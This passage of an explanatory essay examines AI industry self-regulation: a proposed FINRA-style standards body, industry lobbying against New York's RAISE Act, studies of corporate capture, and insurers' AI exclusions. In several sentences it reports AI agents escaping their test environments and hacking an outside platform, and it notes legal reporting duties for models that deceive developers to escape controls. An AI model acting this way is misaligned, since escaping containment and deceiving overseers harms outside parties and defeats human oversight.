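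No launch of the planned standards body had been reported by early December 2026. The main development since The Information's September report has been a separate agreement, the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, independent outside assessments, and a board-level committee at each company to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other".

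Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the accord, although they had opposed the stronger plan a few weeks earlier. That suggests the accord requires little that they were unwilling to do. It did bring in companies that the Authority's three sponsors had left out. It also created a role for the Authority, since the signers will need auditors and somebody has to decide which auditors are competent.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered.

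### What FINRA can do that the Authority could not

The Authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members. It is private and its members fund it, but much of its power comes from the government.

American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered the company to pay customers about $13 million. Its bylaws require more board members from outside the industry than from inside it.

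The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and firms that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. This oversight protects firms from unfair treatment by competitors and lets the public object when a proposed rule is too weak.

FINRA's fines work because membership is compulsory. A broker fined $50 million has to pay, win an appeal or leave the business. If the Authority fined an AI developer the same amount for releasing a model without the required tests, the developer could resign, keep the money and go on selling the model. According to Stan, the companies have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

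A voluntary body could still have some power if outside organizations insisted on membership. Government departments might buy models only from developers that had passed an accredited audit, or insurers might charge other developers more. The chemical distributors' association was able to be strict partly because its members' suppliers applied similar pressure. Without such pressure, the Authority would be closer to the chemical makers' code.

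Government supervision doesn't guarantee good results either. Bernard Madoff had helped govern FINRA's predecessor, which regularly examined his brokerage firm without discovering his fraud. The SEC also examined the firm and missed it.

### The case for industry bodies

The best argument for letting companies do this work is that they know the most. Their staff have tested models that nobody outside has seen, and they learn about new jailbreaks by watching their own users. For the same reason, American officials consulted tobacco companies about a safer cigarette, but those companies misled smokers about low-tar brands.

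Speed is another advantage. The government's rule on automatic braking may take a decade to bind carmakers, while AI models change within months. The Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents on June 3, 2026, while Congress was still deadlocked over AI legislation. But quick advice can still have no effect. The following month, agents from OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, hacked an outside platform. That was too soon to blame the brief, but the Forum has described nothing that could have forced OpenAI to follow it.

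Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator controlled by the White House. Concern about White House control is reasonable, since Trump has called warnings about AI "hoaxes" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026) and a regulator that answered to him might not take them seriously. But an agency with more legal independence could also address that concern, and a body run by three competitors isn't independent in the way Gadinis's argument requires.

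### The case against them

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules, who takes part, and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has his own interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes with all three sponsors.

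His worry still has a sound basis. The Authority would decide which models are advanced enough to need testing. According to 李, it does not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first, but could add them if their models became capable enough. Suppose the required tests cost $5 million per model. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. Even well-intended rules that are justified by the danger could therefore shut out smaller rivals.

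Joint standards could also be too weak. If the three sponsors must agree, the least prepared company can hold back the others, as with the carmakers' joint statements on smog. A regulator could partly avoid this by asking each company separately what it could achieve.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, written for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. This is compatible with the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which said in July that whether a FINRA-style regulator works will depend on its design. The most important design choice is whether a government agency will oversee it, and for now the companies plan to go ahead without that oversight.

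According to 李, an anonymous source who had worked with the Forum told The Information that new organisations may not solve the problem, and that companies and politicians sometimes create them in response to public worry. If the Authority launches and a year later has accredited no auditors and published no incident reports, that will be good evidence for the source's doubts.

### Documented and suspected framing

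The Forum focuses primarily on significant risks to public safety and security, including weapons and advanced cyber threats, according to its annual report. None of its publications' titles as of July 2026 mentions discrimination, jobs or harm to users' mental health. Many of the publications concern misuse, in which an outsider gets a model to do something dangerous. A brief from February 2026 covers "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission. This can spread dangerous abilities, but it also takes customers from the Forum's members.

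The July incident shows that misuse isn't the only danger, since nobody had jailbroken OpenAI's agents. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack. The Forum covers agents and some kinds of autonomous behaviour, but a company ignoring staff concerns is a different subject, and a body governed by six companies is badly placed to investigate one of them.

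The members' choice of subjects fits Kayser-Bril's view that talk of catastrophe serves to distract from present harms. It fits an innocent explanation equally well, because competitors have more to gain from cooperating on bioweapons and hacking than on hiring software, and other organisations already study discrimination. The philanthropic donors to the AI Safety Fund chose the same kind of research, though they had no AI products to protect.

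Critics also distrust the companies' motives for seeking relief from antitrust law. The law might treat an agreement to delay new models much as it treated the carmakers' alleged delays. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such agreements need special protection. The companies' internal papers might show what they intended. Without those papers, outsiders can learn more from what the companies agree to publish, such as a count of shared warnings, ratings of each member's jailbreaks, and a list of withheld research.

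## Industry campaigns over New York's AI safety law

The Frontier Model Forum works mostly through technical papers and private agreements among its members. Other industry groups argue about AI in public, and many of them opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Their letters and advertisements are easy to find, so outsiders can check their claims without waiting for a lawsuit.

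The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after its sponsors agreed to rewrite most of it. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What the bill required

The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, aimed the bill at the largest developers. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Each company would have had to write a safety plan, publish it with sensitive parts blacked out, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

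A company could not release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. Companies also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm.

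The version Gounardes introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was stricter. It required a yearly audit by an outside firm and publication of the auditor's report. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, legislators dropped the audits before the final vote, and Bores says they did so because the industry refused to accept them.

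### Who opposed it

On May 12, 2025, eight organisations and one individual sent legislators a joint letter, R Street's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025). The signers included trade associations such as NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance and CCIA, and think tanks such as the R Street Institute. A group of venture capitalists followed with a letter on May 29, which appeared in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Five days after the bill passed, *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025) urged Governor Hochul to veto it.

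The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, appealed to voters. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Google showed the network's advertisements against the RAISE Act more than 6 million times. One contract paid for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media, and some Facebook advertisements came with a form letter to the governor. Such letters may be sincere, but they are poor evidence of how many people cared about the bill before the campaign.

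The AI Alliance promotes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its members include Meta, IBM and Intel, as well as New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and other universities. In June, it called the bill's duties "unworkable" in a letter written on behalf of companies, nonprofits and "academic experts" (AI Alliance, 2025). From November 23, it ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than 2 million people, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* in The Verge (Field, 2025).

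Field asked nine of the universities and engineering schools whether they knew about the campaign, and none gave a substantive answer. There is no evidence that any of them approved it, although a legislator who saw the membership list might have assumed they had. Field also listed several universities' ties to AI companies. Most of those ties were to Anthropic, which had supported a similar law in California, so they do little to explain why the universities appeared to oppose New York's law.

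Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in August 2025 with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). When Bores ran for Congress, the network set out to defeat him, while Anthropic backed committees that supported him. By the eve of the June 2026 primary, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent more than $15 million on advertising for and against Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The American Association of University Professors helped fund another committee supporting Bores, as Wimbish reported in *The American Prospect*, so the AI Alliance's membership list was a poor guide to academics' views.

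### Checking the opponents' claims

The opponents argued mostly that the bill would be costly and was vaguely worded. They gave figures for the size of New York's technology industry but did not estimate what the bill would cost it, so nobody can check afterwards whether they exaggerated the cost, as people could with the vinyl chloride forecasts. They also cited no research on how dangerous frontier models were. The table lists their main factual claims, including several from American Innovators Network's campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*.

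| Claim | Made by | Source given | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York has more than 2,000 AI startups | R Street and co-signers | A count by Tech:NYC, an industry group that lobbied against the bill | The size of the industry, but no effect of the bill |
| New York has 400,000 high-tech jobs | AI Alliance | The state's economic development agency | Existing jobs, with no estimate of losses |
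| "Hundreds of thousands" of jobs are at risk | American Innovators Network | None | No estimate of losses |
| The bill will eventually reach every startup | American Innovators Network | None | False under the bill's definitions |
| Companies might need approval before releasing a model | R Street and co-signers | The bill | The bill had no approval step |
| Europe's approach has "proven detrimental" to growth | Hedger | None | Europe's duties for general-purpose AI models had not yet begun |
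| Independent AI auditors are "nascent at best" | Venture capitalists, in Empire Report | None | Plausible in 2025, and legislators dropped the audits |
| The harms are "hypothetical" | AI Alliance | None | No disaster on that scale had happened, but developers had reported warning signs |

The American Innovators Network argued that every startup would eventually reach $100 million in training costs because those costs add up over a company's life. But the bill counted only money spent on training frontier models. A model normally counted as one only if its own training cost more than $100 million, or more than $5 million if the developer had trained it on a frontier model's output. A startup that spent $3 million a year training small models would not have come under the law, even after its total spending passed $100 million.

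The opponents also contradicted one another. The network complained that the bill would burden small companies, while the AI Alliance complained that it left some of them out no matter how risky their models were. The venture capitalists wrote that AI companies in New York City had received more than $27 billion since 2019. The AI Alliance put the figure at more than $21 billion, even though it was counting the whole state and starting from 2018.

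CCIA (2025) argued that developers should not be liable for what other people do with their models, just as an engine maker isn't liable when a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes. The bill as introduced partly addressed this objection by holding a developer responsible for harm that someone else inflicted only if the developer had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". Neither CCIA nor the joint letter mentioned this limit. CCIA's point about open models was stronger, because a developer can't take back published weights or see how people use them.

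The bill's supporters cited better sources, but their case also had gaps. The press release *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) linked to an international scientific report on AI safety and to OpenAI's own account of its latest model. OpenAI had found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices. This is good evidence of a danger, but Gounardes did not estimate how much the bill would reduce it.

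Some supporters hoped for more than the bill could do. In Tech Oversight's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), parents, some of whom had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media, urged the governor to sign it. As the American Innovators Network pointed out, the bill covered disasters that kill or injure 100 people, so it would have done little to prevent deaths like those.

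### How the final law differed

In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a text almost identical to SB 53, the California AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed that September. Legislators then won back several stricter provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The table compares the bill they had passed with the final text published by the New York State Senate.

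| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Spent over $100 million training frontier models | Trained a frontier model and have annual revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report if it results in death or injury |
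| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Smallest disaster in view | 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 |

Some accounts of the changes contain errors. Field wrote that Hochul had lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents, but legislators kept it at 72 hours after she proposed 15 days, as in California. San Francisco Public Press, whose reporting was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, called the new system an exercise in documenting disasters after they happen. That is mostly right, but a company must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

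The new definition would probably have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked an outside platform. If Hochul had signed the bill unchanged, it would have been in force by then, and OpenAI would arguably have had to report the escape within 72 hours as a critical failure of its controls. Under the amended law, an incident without deaths or injuries would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way just described, or if the hack had caused more than $1 billion in damage.

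The amended law is stronger in other ways. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and must publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The public will learn less about incidents, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028 the office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly summary without company names.

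Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their own models. A trade association that made such a statement for them would probably not break this rule, because it trains no models. As in the tobacco industry, a company could benefit from a claim it would not risk making itself.

### Did the campaign change the law?

Opponents failed to get a veto, but the final law gave them much of what they wanted. It drops the audits and the ban on release, and cuts the fines to a tenth of their former size. It also states that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, which was CCIA's main concern. After the signing, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, but still complained about a growing "patchwork" of state laws.

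Gounardes told the Public Press that legislators had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. But letters to legislators ran 73 to 6 in the bill's favour, so Hochul was not simply following the volume of mail. People on both sides raised money for her. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election, and the president of Tech:NYC and an investor behind Leading the Future helped her raise funds in San Francisco.

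Hochul's explanation was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT. The bill's opponents had said much the same, and the objection is reasonable because nobody had tested in court what an "unreasonable" risk from an AI model would mean. A governor could also prefer one set of rules for New York and California without any lobbying.

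The industry's strongest influence on New York's law may have come earlier, in California. Legislators there removed outside audits, reduced fines and relaxed reporting duties after technology lobbyists objected to early drafts. About 95 percent of the provisions that New York borrowed match California's text, according to the Public Press. New York could therefore have imported the industry's preferences without any lobbying in Albany. California's legislature refused to release its correspondence with companies, so outsiders can't tell who asked for which change.

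### Wider studies of influence

One state's law can't show how AI companies usually influence policy. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly. They collected 27 known patterns of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of the public. They searched for those patterns in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over Europe's AI law and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

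They found 249 cases. The most common were attempts to control the public story, especially by arguing that "regulation stifles innovation", and ways of getting round the law, including disputed readings of copyright, privacy, antitrust and labour rules. The New York campaign fits this pattern, since opponents of the RAISE Act relied heavily on the innovation argument.

The number 249 does not measure how often companies influence policy, because journalists report conflicts and scandals more readily than routine meetings and rarely see private lobbying. The four events were also times when companies had the most reason to speak up. A company that truthfully argues that a rule is excessive would seem to fit the same category as one that invents the claim. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers could not show that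 companies' attempts at capture caused citizens' loss of influence.

Interviews can reveal some of what journalists miss. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a paper presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI ethics. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers discuss, 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions from a small group, some of whom may have relied on the same news stories as everyone else.

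Lobbying disclosures are more complete than news stories but less detailed. Public Citizen, one of the groups suing the five AI developers, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, up from about 1,550 the year before. The total includes lobbyists for companies that only use AI, and it counts someone who raised the subject once the same as someone who worked on it all year. The increase shows how quickly interest grew, but not what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it.

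In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla found that most of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. This funding gives the companies a chance to influence research, as the experts in the interview study suspected. But neither study compared the conclusions of company-funded AI research with those of other research, as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs, so neither shows that company funding affects conclusions.

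### Waiting for better evidence

R Street and its co-signers called the RAISE Act "premature" because its supporters had not shown that it would make AI safer. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that such demands can delay rules indefinitely. They write that evidence is valuable, but that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to put off regulation. They recommend that governments begin with rules that help people find and study the risks.

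The problem is worse for AI because developers hold much of the evidence. Suppose a company's private tests show that a model can help a novice make a weapon, but legislators will act only on published proof. The company can then prevent a law by keeping its tests private, without saying anything false.

The signers of the joint letter made the serious counterargument that laws based on weak evidence can do harm. They argued that any sweeping rule needs a clear goal and a case that its benefits exceed its costs, including the innovation it prevents. The AI Alliance gave a good example. The bill sorted models by the computing power used to train them, but as methods improve, a smaller model may become just as dangerous as a regulated one. The final law kept a computing threshold and added a revenue threshold, which is an even weaker indicator of danger.

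The argument that evidence is lacking is strongest against rules that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a ban on release. It is much weaker against audits, test records and incident reports, which would have supplied some of the evidence that opponents said was missing. The signers of the joint letter objected to both the audits and the lack of proof. Their demand for evidence would have been more convincing if they had supported reporting rules and opposed the rest.

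### Do companies understate or overstate the danger?

Kayser-Bril suspects AI executives of playing up catastrophe, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made a related charge. In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. On this view, companies talk about danger to win rules that protect them from competitors.

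The New York record gives little support to the charge that the AI industry as a whole sought regulation to keep out small rivals. A law designed for that purpose would have covered small companies, but both versions of the RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with very large training budgets or revenues. Most leading developers also did not want even the milder California law. Anthropic was the only major developer that publicly supported it, according to the Public Press, while Meta put $65 million into political committees that mostly backed candidates friendly to technology companies.

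The charge fits Anthropic better than the others. Anthropic lobbied on California's bill before endorsing it, and it backed the committees that supported Bores. The final New York law requires practices that the major developers already follow, so it burdens a company that already publishes safety plans the least. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would have done the same things. Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, so the company would have to sacrifice a lot to gain an advantage this way, although a slowdown hurts a company near the front less than one trying to catch up.

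The charge that companies understate risk also needs qualifying, because the associations rarely claimed that AI was safe. They called disasters hypothetical and then wrote about jobs, startups and open software, so legislators who read only their letters would have learned almost nothing about what the models could do. This is closer to selective reporting than to the tobacco companies' denials. "Hypothetical" was accurate, because no AI model had caused harm on the scale the bill described, but the word would also have described the 1984 Bhopal disaster before it happened.

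OpenAI's case shows that both charges can oversimplify. Its staff reported that a model was close to helping novices with biological threats, while its president helped fund a committee whose leaders said that bills like the RAISE Act threatened American competitiveness. Both statements could be true, and a company that describes a danger accurately may still oppose a law about it.

The AI companies have also failed to keep the "united front" that the Tobacco Institute demanded of its members. Anthropic funded one side of an election and OpenAI's backers funded the other, and each side had a reason to expose the other's weak arguments. Outsiders can use that disagreement to check each side's claims.

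## What insurers reveal about AI risk

Outsiders can learn something from how insurers treat AI, but often less about how likely AI is to cause harm than about which losses insurers can afford to cover. Insurers' decisions look like a more neutral guide to AI risk than AI companies' letters to legislators, because an insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the claims, while an AI company that plays one down loses very little if it turns out to be wrong. Since 2025 many American insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies, while a few have begun to sell coverage for it. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has also published a study of robotaxi claims together with the company that runs the robotaxis.

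### Prices, limits and refusals

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects, its running costs, and a return for the investors whose money backs its policies. Someone who sees only the price can't tell whether it rose because the insurer expects more claims or because nervous investors want a higher return. A limit, the most a policy will pay, shows how much the insurer is prepared to lose on one customer. An exclusion shows that the insurer won't cover a kind of loss at the price it charges, but not why.

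Insurers often exclude a risk for reasons that have little to do with how common the harm is. They readily cover dented cars, which are very common, and usually exclude war, which almost never damages an American home. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses a standard list into six conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses must happen by chance and independently of one another, the insurer must be able to estimate them, and the worst possible loss must be limited. Customers must not cause losses on purpose, and the premium must be acceptable to both sides.

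American insurers generally have to file the wording of their ordinary policies with state regulators, where the public can read it. They rarely publish their claims records or pricing models. The public can therefore see that an insurer has refused to cover a risk, but usually not the evidence behind that decision.

### The generative AI exclusions

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so an insurer might have had to pay for an AI error as it would for any other. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when they found they were covering data breaches they had never priced. They responded by excluding hacking from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

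Most American insurers base their general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to other people, on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the advertising claims, and CG 35 08 applies to products and finished work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for an association of insurance agents, quotes Verisk as saying the forms let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure". That describes the risk as new but doesn't indicate how large it is.

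In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI losses from coverage. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Berkley wanted to exclude every claim stemming from AI, whether generative or not. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase. AIG's prediction is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because claims tend to increase as more businesses adopt a technology, even if it is getting safer.

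The words "arising out of" could apply even when AI played only a small part in a job. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. It is also unclear what counts as generative AI under Verisk's definition, which covers any trained model that can create "content or responses". Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system that approves a whole production run of defective parts. A court would have to decide whether approving a part counts as a response.

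### How widely insurers use them

Nobody has published a count of the insurance policies that exclude generative AI. The best figures on the exclusions insurers have filed come from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. It searched state filings up to July 31, 2026 and found 4,078 records of these exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Minnesota was the only state with no records. Trades Coverage may gain business when contractors worry about gaps in their cover, but anyone can check its count against the public filings.

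A record is a filing in one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states can create 40 records. The insurer may then attach the form to every policy or to none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the 2,369 records, but they don't support the headline because they count filings rather than policies. The article does show that large insurers took an interest quickly, since Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own versions by April.

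In July 2026, Insurance Journal cautioned in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that it might not become clear how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies. Two months later, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. State filings also omit specialist insurers that do not have to submit their wording, so the number of exclusions on offer is probably higher than the filings show.

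### Why insurers refuse losses that arrive together

Insurers worry most about correlated loss, in which many customers claim at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, another account of the *Financial Times* story. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that led to "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

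According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), more than 80 percent of business AI deployments depend on models from three providers. A fault in one of those models could cause thousands of unrelated businesses to make the same error in the same week.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. It will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much yearly costs differ from the average, is about $3.15 million, and a year costing more than $20 million should occur less than once in 500 years. Now suppose that all the customers use the same model, so either all of them claim or none do. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 billion loss.

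The insurer must hold enough money to pay claims in a bad year, and investors expect a return for putting that money at risk. If they want 5 percent a year, they will want $1.5 million on the $30 million that is ample for the independent claims. With the expected claims added, each policy costs $11,500. The correlated claims require about $1 billion, so investors want $50 million and each policy costs $60,000. Few businesses would pay that much to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, so the insurer would probably exclude the risk.

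The chance of harm to each customer can be the same whether failures are shared or separate. An AI exclusion may therefore show only that insurers cannot price the risk, not that harm is likely. It isn't evidence that AI is safe either, since insurers would also exclude a technology that caused constant damage. The exclusions do suggest that insurers take shared failures seriously. The public also has reason to worry about them, because a fault that hits many hospitals or banks at once does more harm than the same number of separate faults.

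An insurer can also profit from an exclusion for reasons unrelated to AI. If it adds one without lowering the premium, it earns more on every policy. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed on all subjects in the first months of the year. Exclusions made up 38 percent, twice the share of forms that extended cover. Customers can normally switch to a more generous insurer, but that becomes harder if most insurers adopt the same standard wording.

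### Insurers that sell AI cover

An insurer that sells AI cover gives outsiders better evidence about the risk than one that refuses to, because it loses money if it misjudges the risk. Munich Re has insured customers since 2018 against model drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as real-world data diverges from its training data. Armilla began selling AI liability cover in April 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's market in London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly that July. Testudo, another new company, told S&P Global that it wanted to enter the market early.

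Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI failure and misuse with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers specialise. Munich Re emphasised drift, Armilla emphasised false statements by AI models, and Coalition offered help after deepfake fraud. These losses tend to strike one customer at a time, as we would expect from the example of the 1,000 policies. The comparison's weakness, which Leung and colleagues acknowledge, is that it relies on insurers' public claims. If a company advertised cover for false statements, they counted the risk as covered, although the contract might not cover it. They therefore treat their count of covered risks as an upper limit.

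Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. Insurers usually start with small policies, collect claims data and then expand. Trout and colleagues doubt this will work for AI agents. The length of the tasks agents can complete alone was doubling roughly every four months, so old claims data would soon be misleading. They want insurers to base prices partly on tests of each system's current performance.

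Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market, and the co-authors include employees of insurers, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Trout vouches for every claim in the paper. Some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. It suggests that insurers underestimate AI risk, citing two surveys. In one, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed the risk adequately, while in the other, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents. But a business can manage a risk adequately without a mature system, especially if it barely uses agents.

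### Who pays for the audits

Insurers that cover AI need a way to tell careful customers from careless ones. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should promote good practice instead of excluding AI from coverage. An insurer that excludes AI losses no longer has a financial reason to inspect how its customers use AI.

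Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider which standards a customer has been audited against and to use the customer's audit report to decide faster. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. AIUC has written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and sells insurance alongside it.

Under this arrangement, the customer would normally hire and pay the auditor. The auditor has a reason to be lenient, because a customer that fails an audit may hire a different auditor the next year. The customer also wants a good report, since it could lower the insurance premium. The chemical makers' outside auditors were in a similar position, and their audits had no measurable effect on emissions.

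An insurer loses money if it accepts a lax audit and, unlike the neighbours of a chemical plant, it can refuse reports from auditors whose customers keep making claims. This check only works if the company that approves the auditor also pays the claims. Many insurance startups design and sell policies on behalf of larger insurers and earn a commission on each sale. Unless their contracts make them share the losses, they may earn more by approving customers than by turning them away. A startup that also wrote the standard has a further reason to want many companies to pass.

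When a company has AI insurance, observers should ask who paid for the audit, who bears the losses, and how large the policy's limit is. A $1 million limit gives an insurer little reason to examine a model closely.

Claims records could eventually be more useful than audits. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that would combine public reports of AI incidents with insurers' private records, but they describe it as a resource for the industry. Car insurers' data arm publishes loss figures that car buyers can look up. If only insurers could read the AI database, it would help them set prices more accurately, but the public couldn't see which models caused the claims.

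### The Waymo and Swiss Re study

Robotaxis already have a long enough claims history for such comparisons. In 2022 Swiss Re began a research partnership with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Two years later, employees of both companies published a comparison of Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers.

Waymo (2024) counted third-party liability claims, in which someone asks a driver's insurer to pay for an injury or damage the driver caused. This measure is sensible because people have a financial reason to report their losses, whereas many minor crashes never reach the police. The human comparison used Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted to match the areas where Waymo operated. According to Waymo, human drivers would be expected to generate 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the study's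 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 9 and 2, which is 88 and 92 percent fewer.

Part of the gap could have come from comparing new robotaxis with old cars, so the researchers also compared the robotaxis with 2018 to 2021 models that had features such as automatic braking. The reductions were still 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries.

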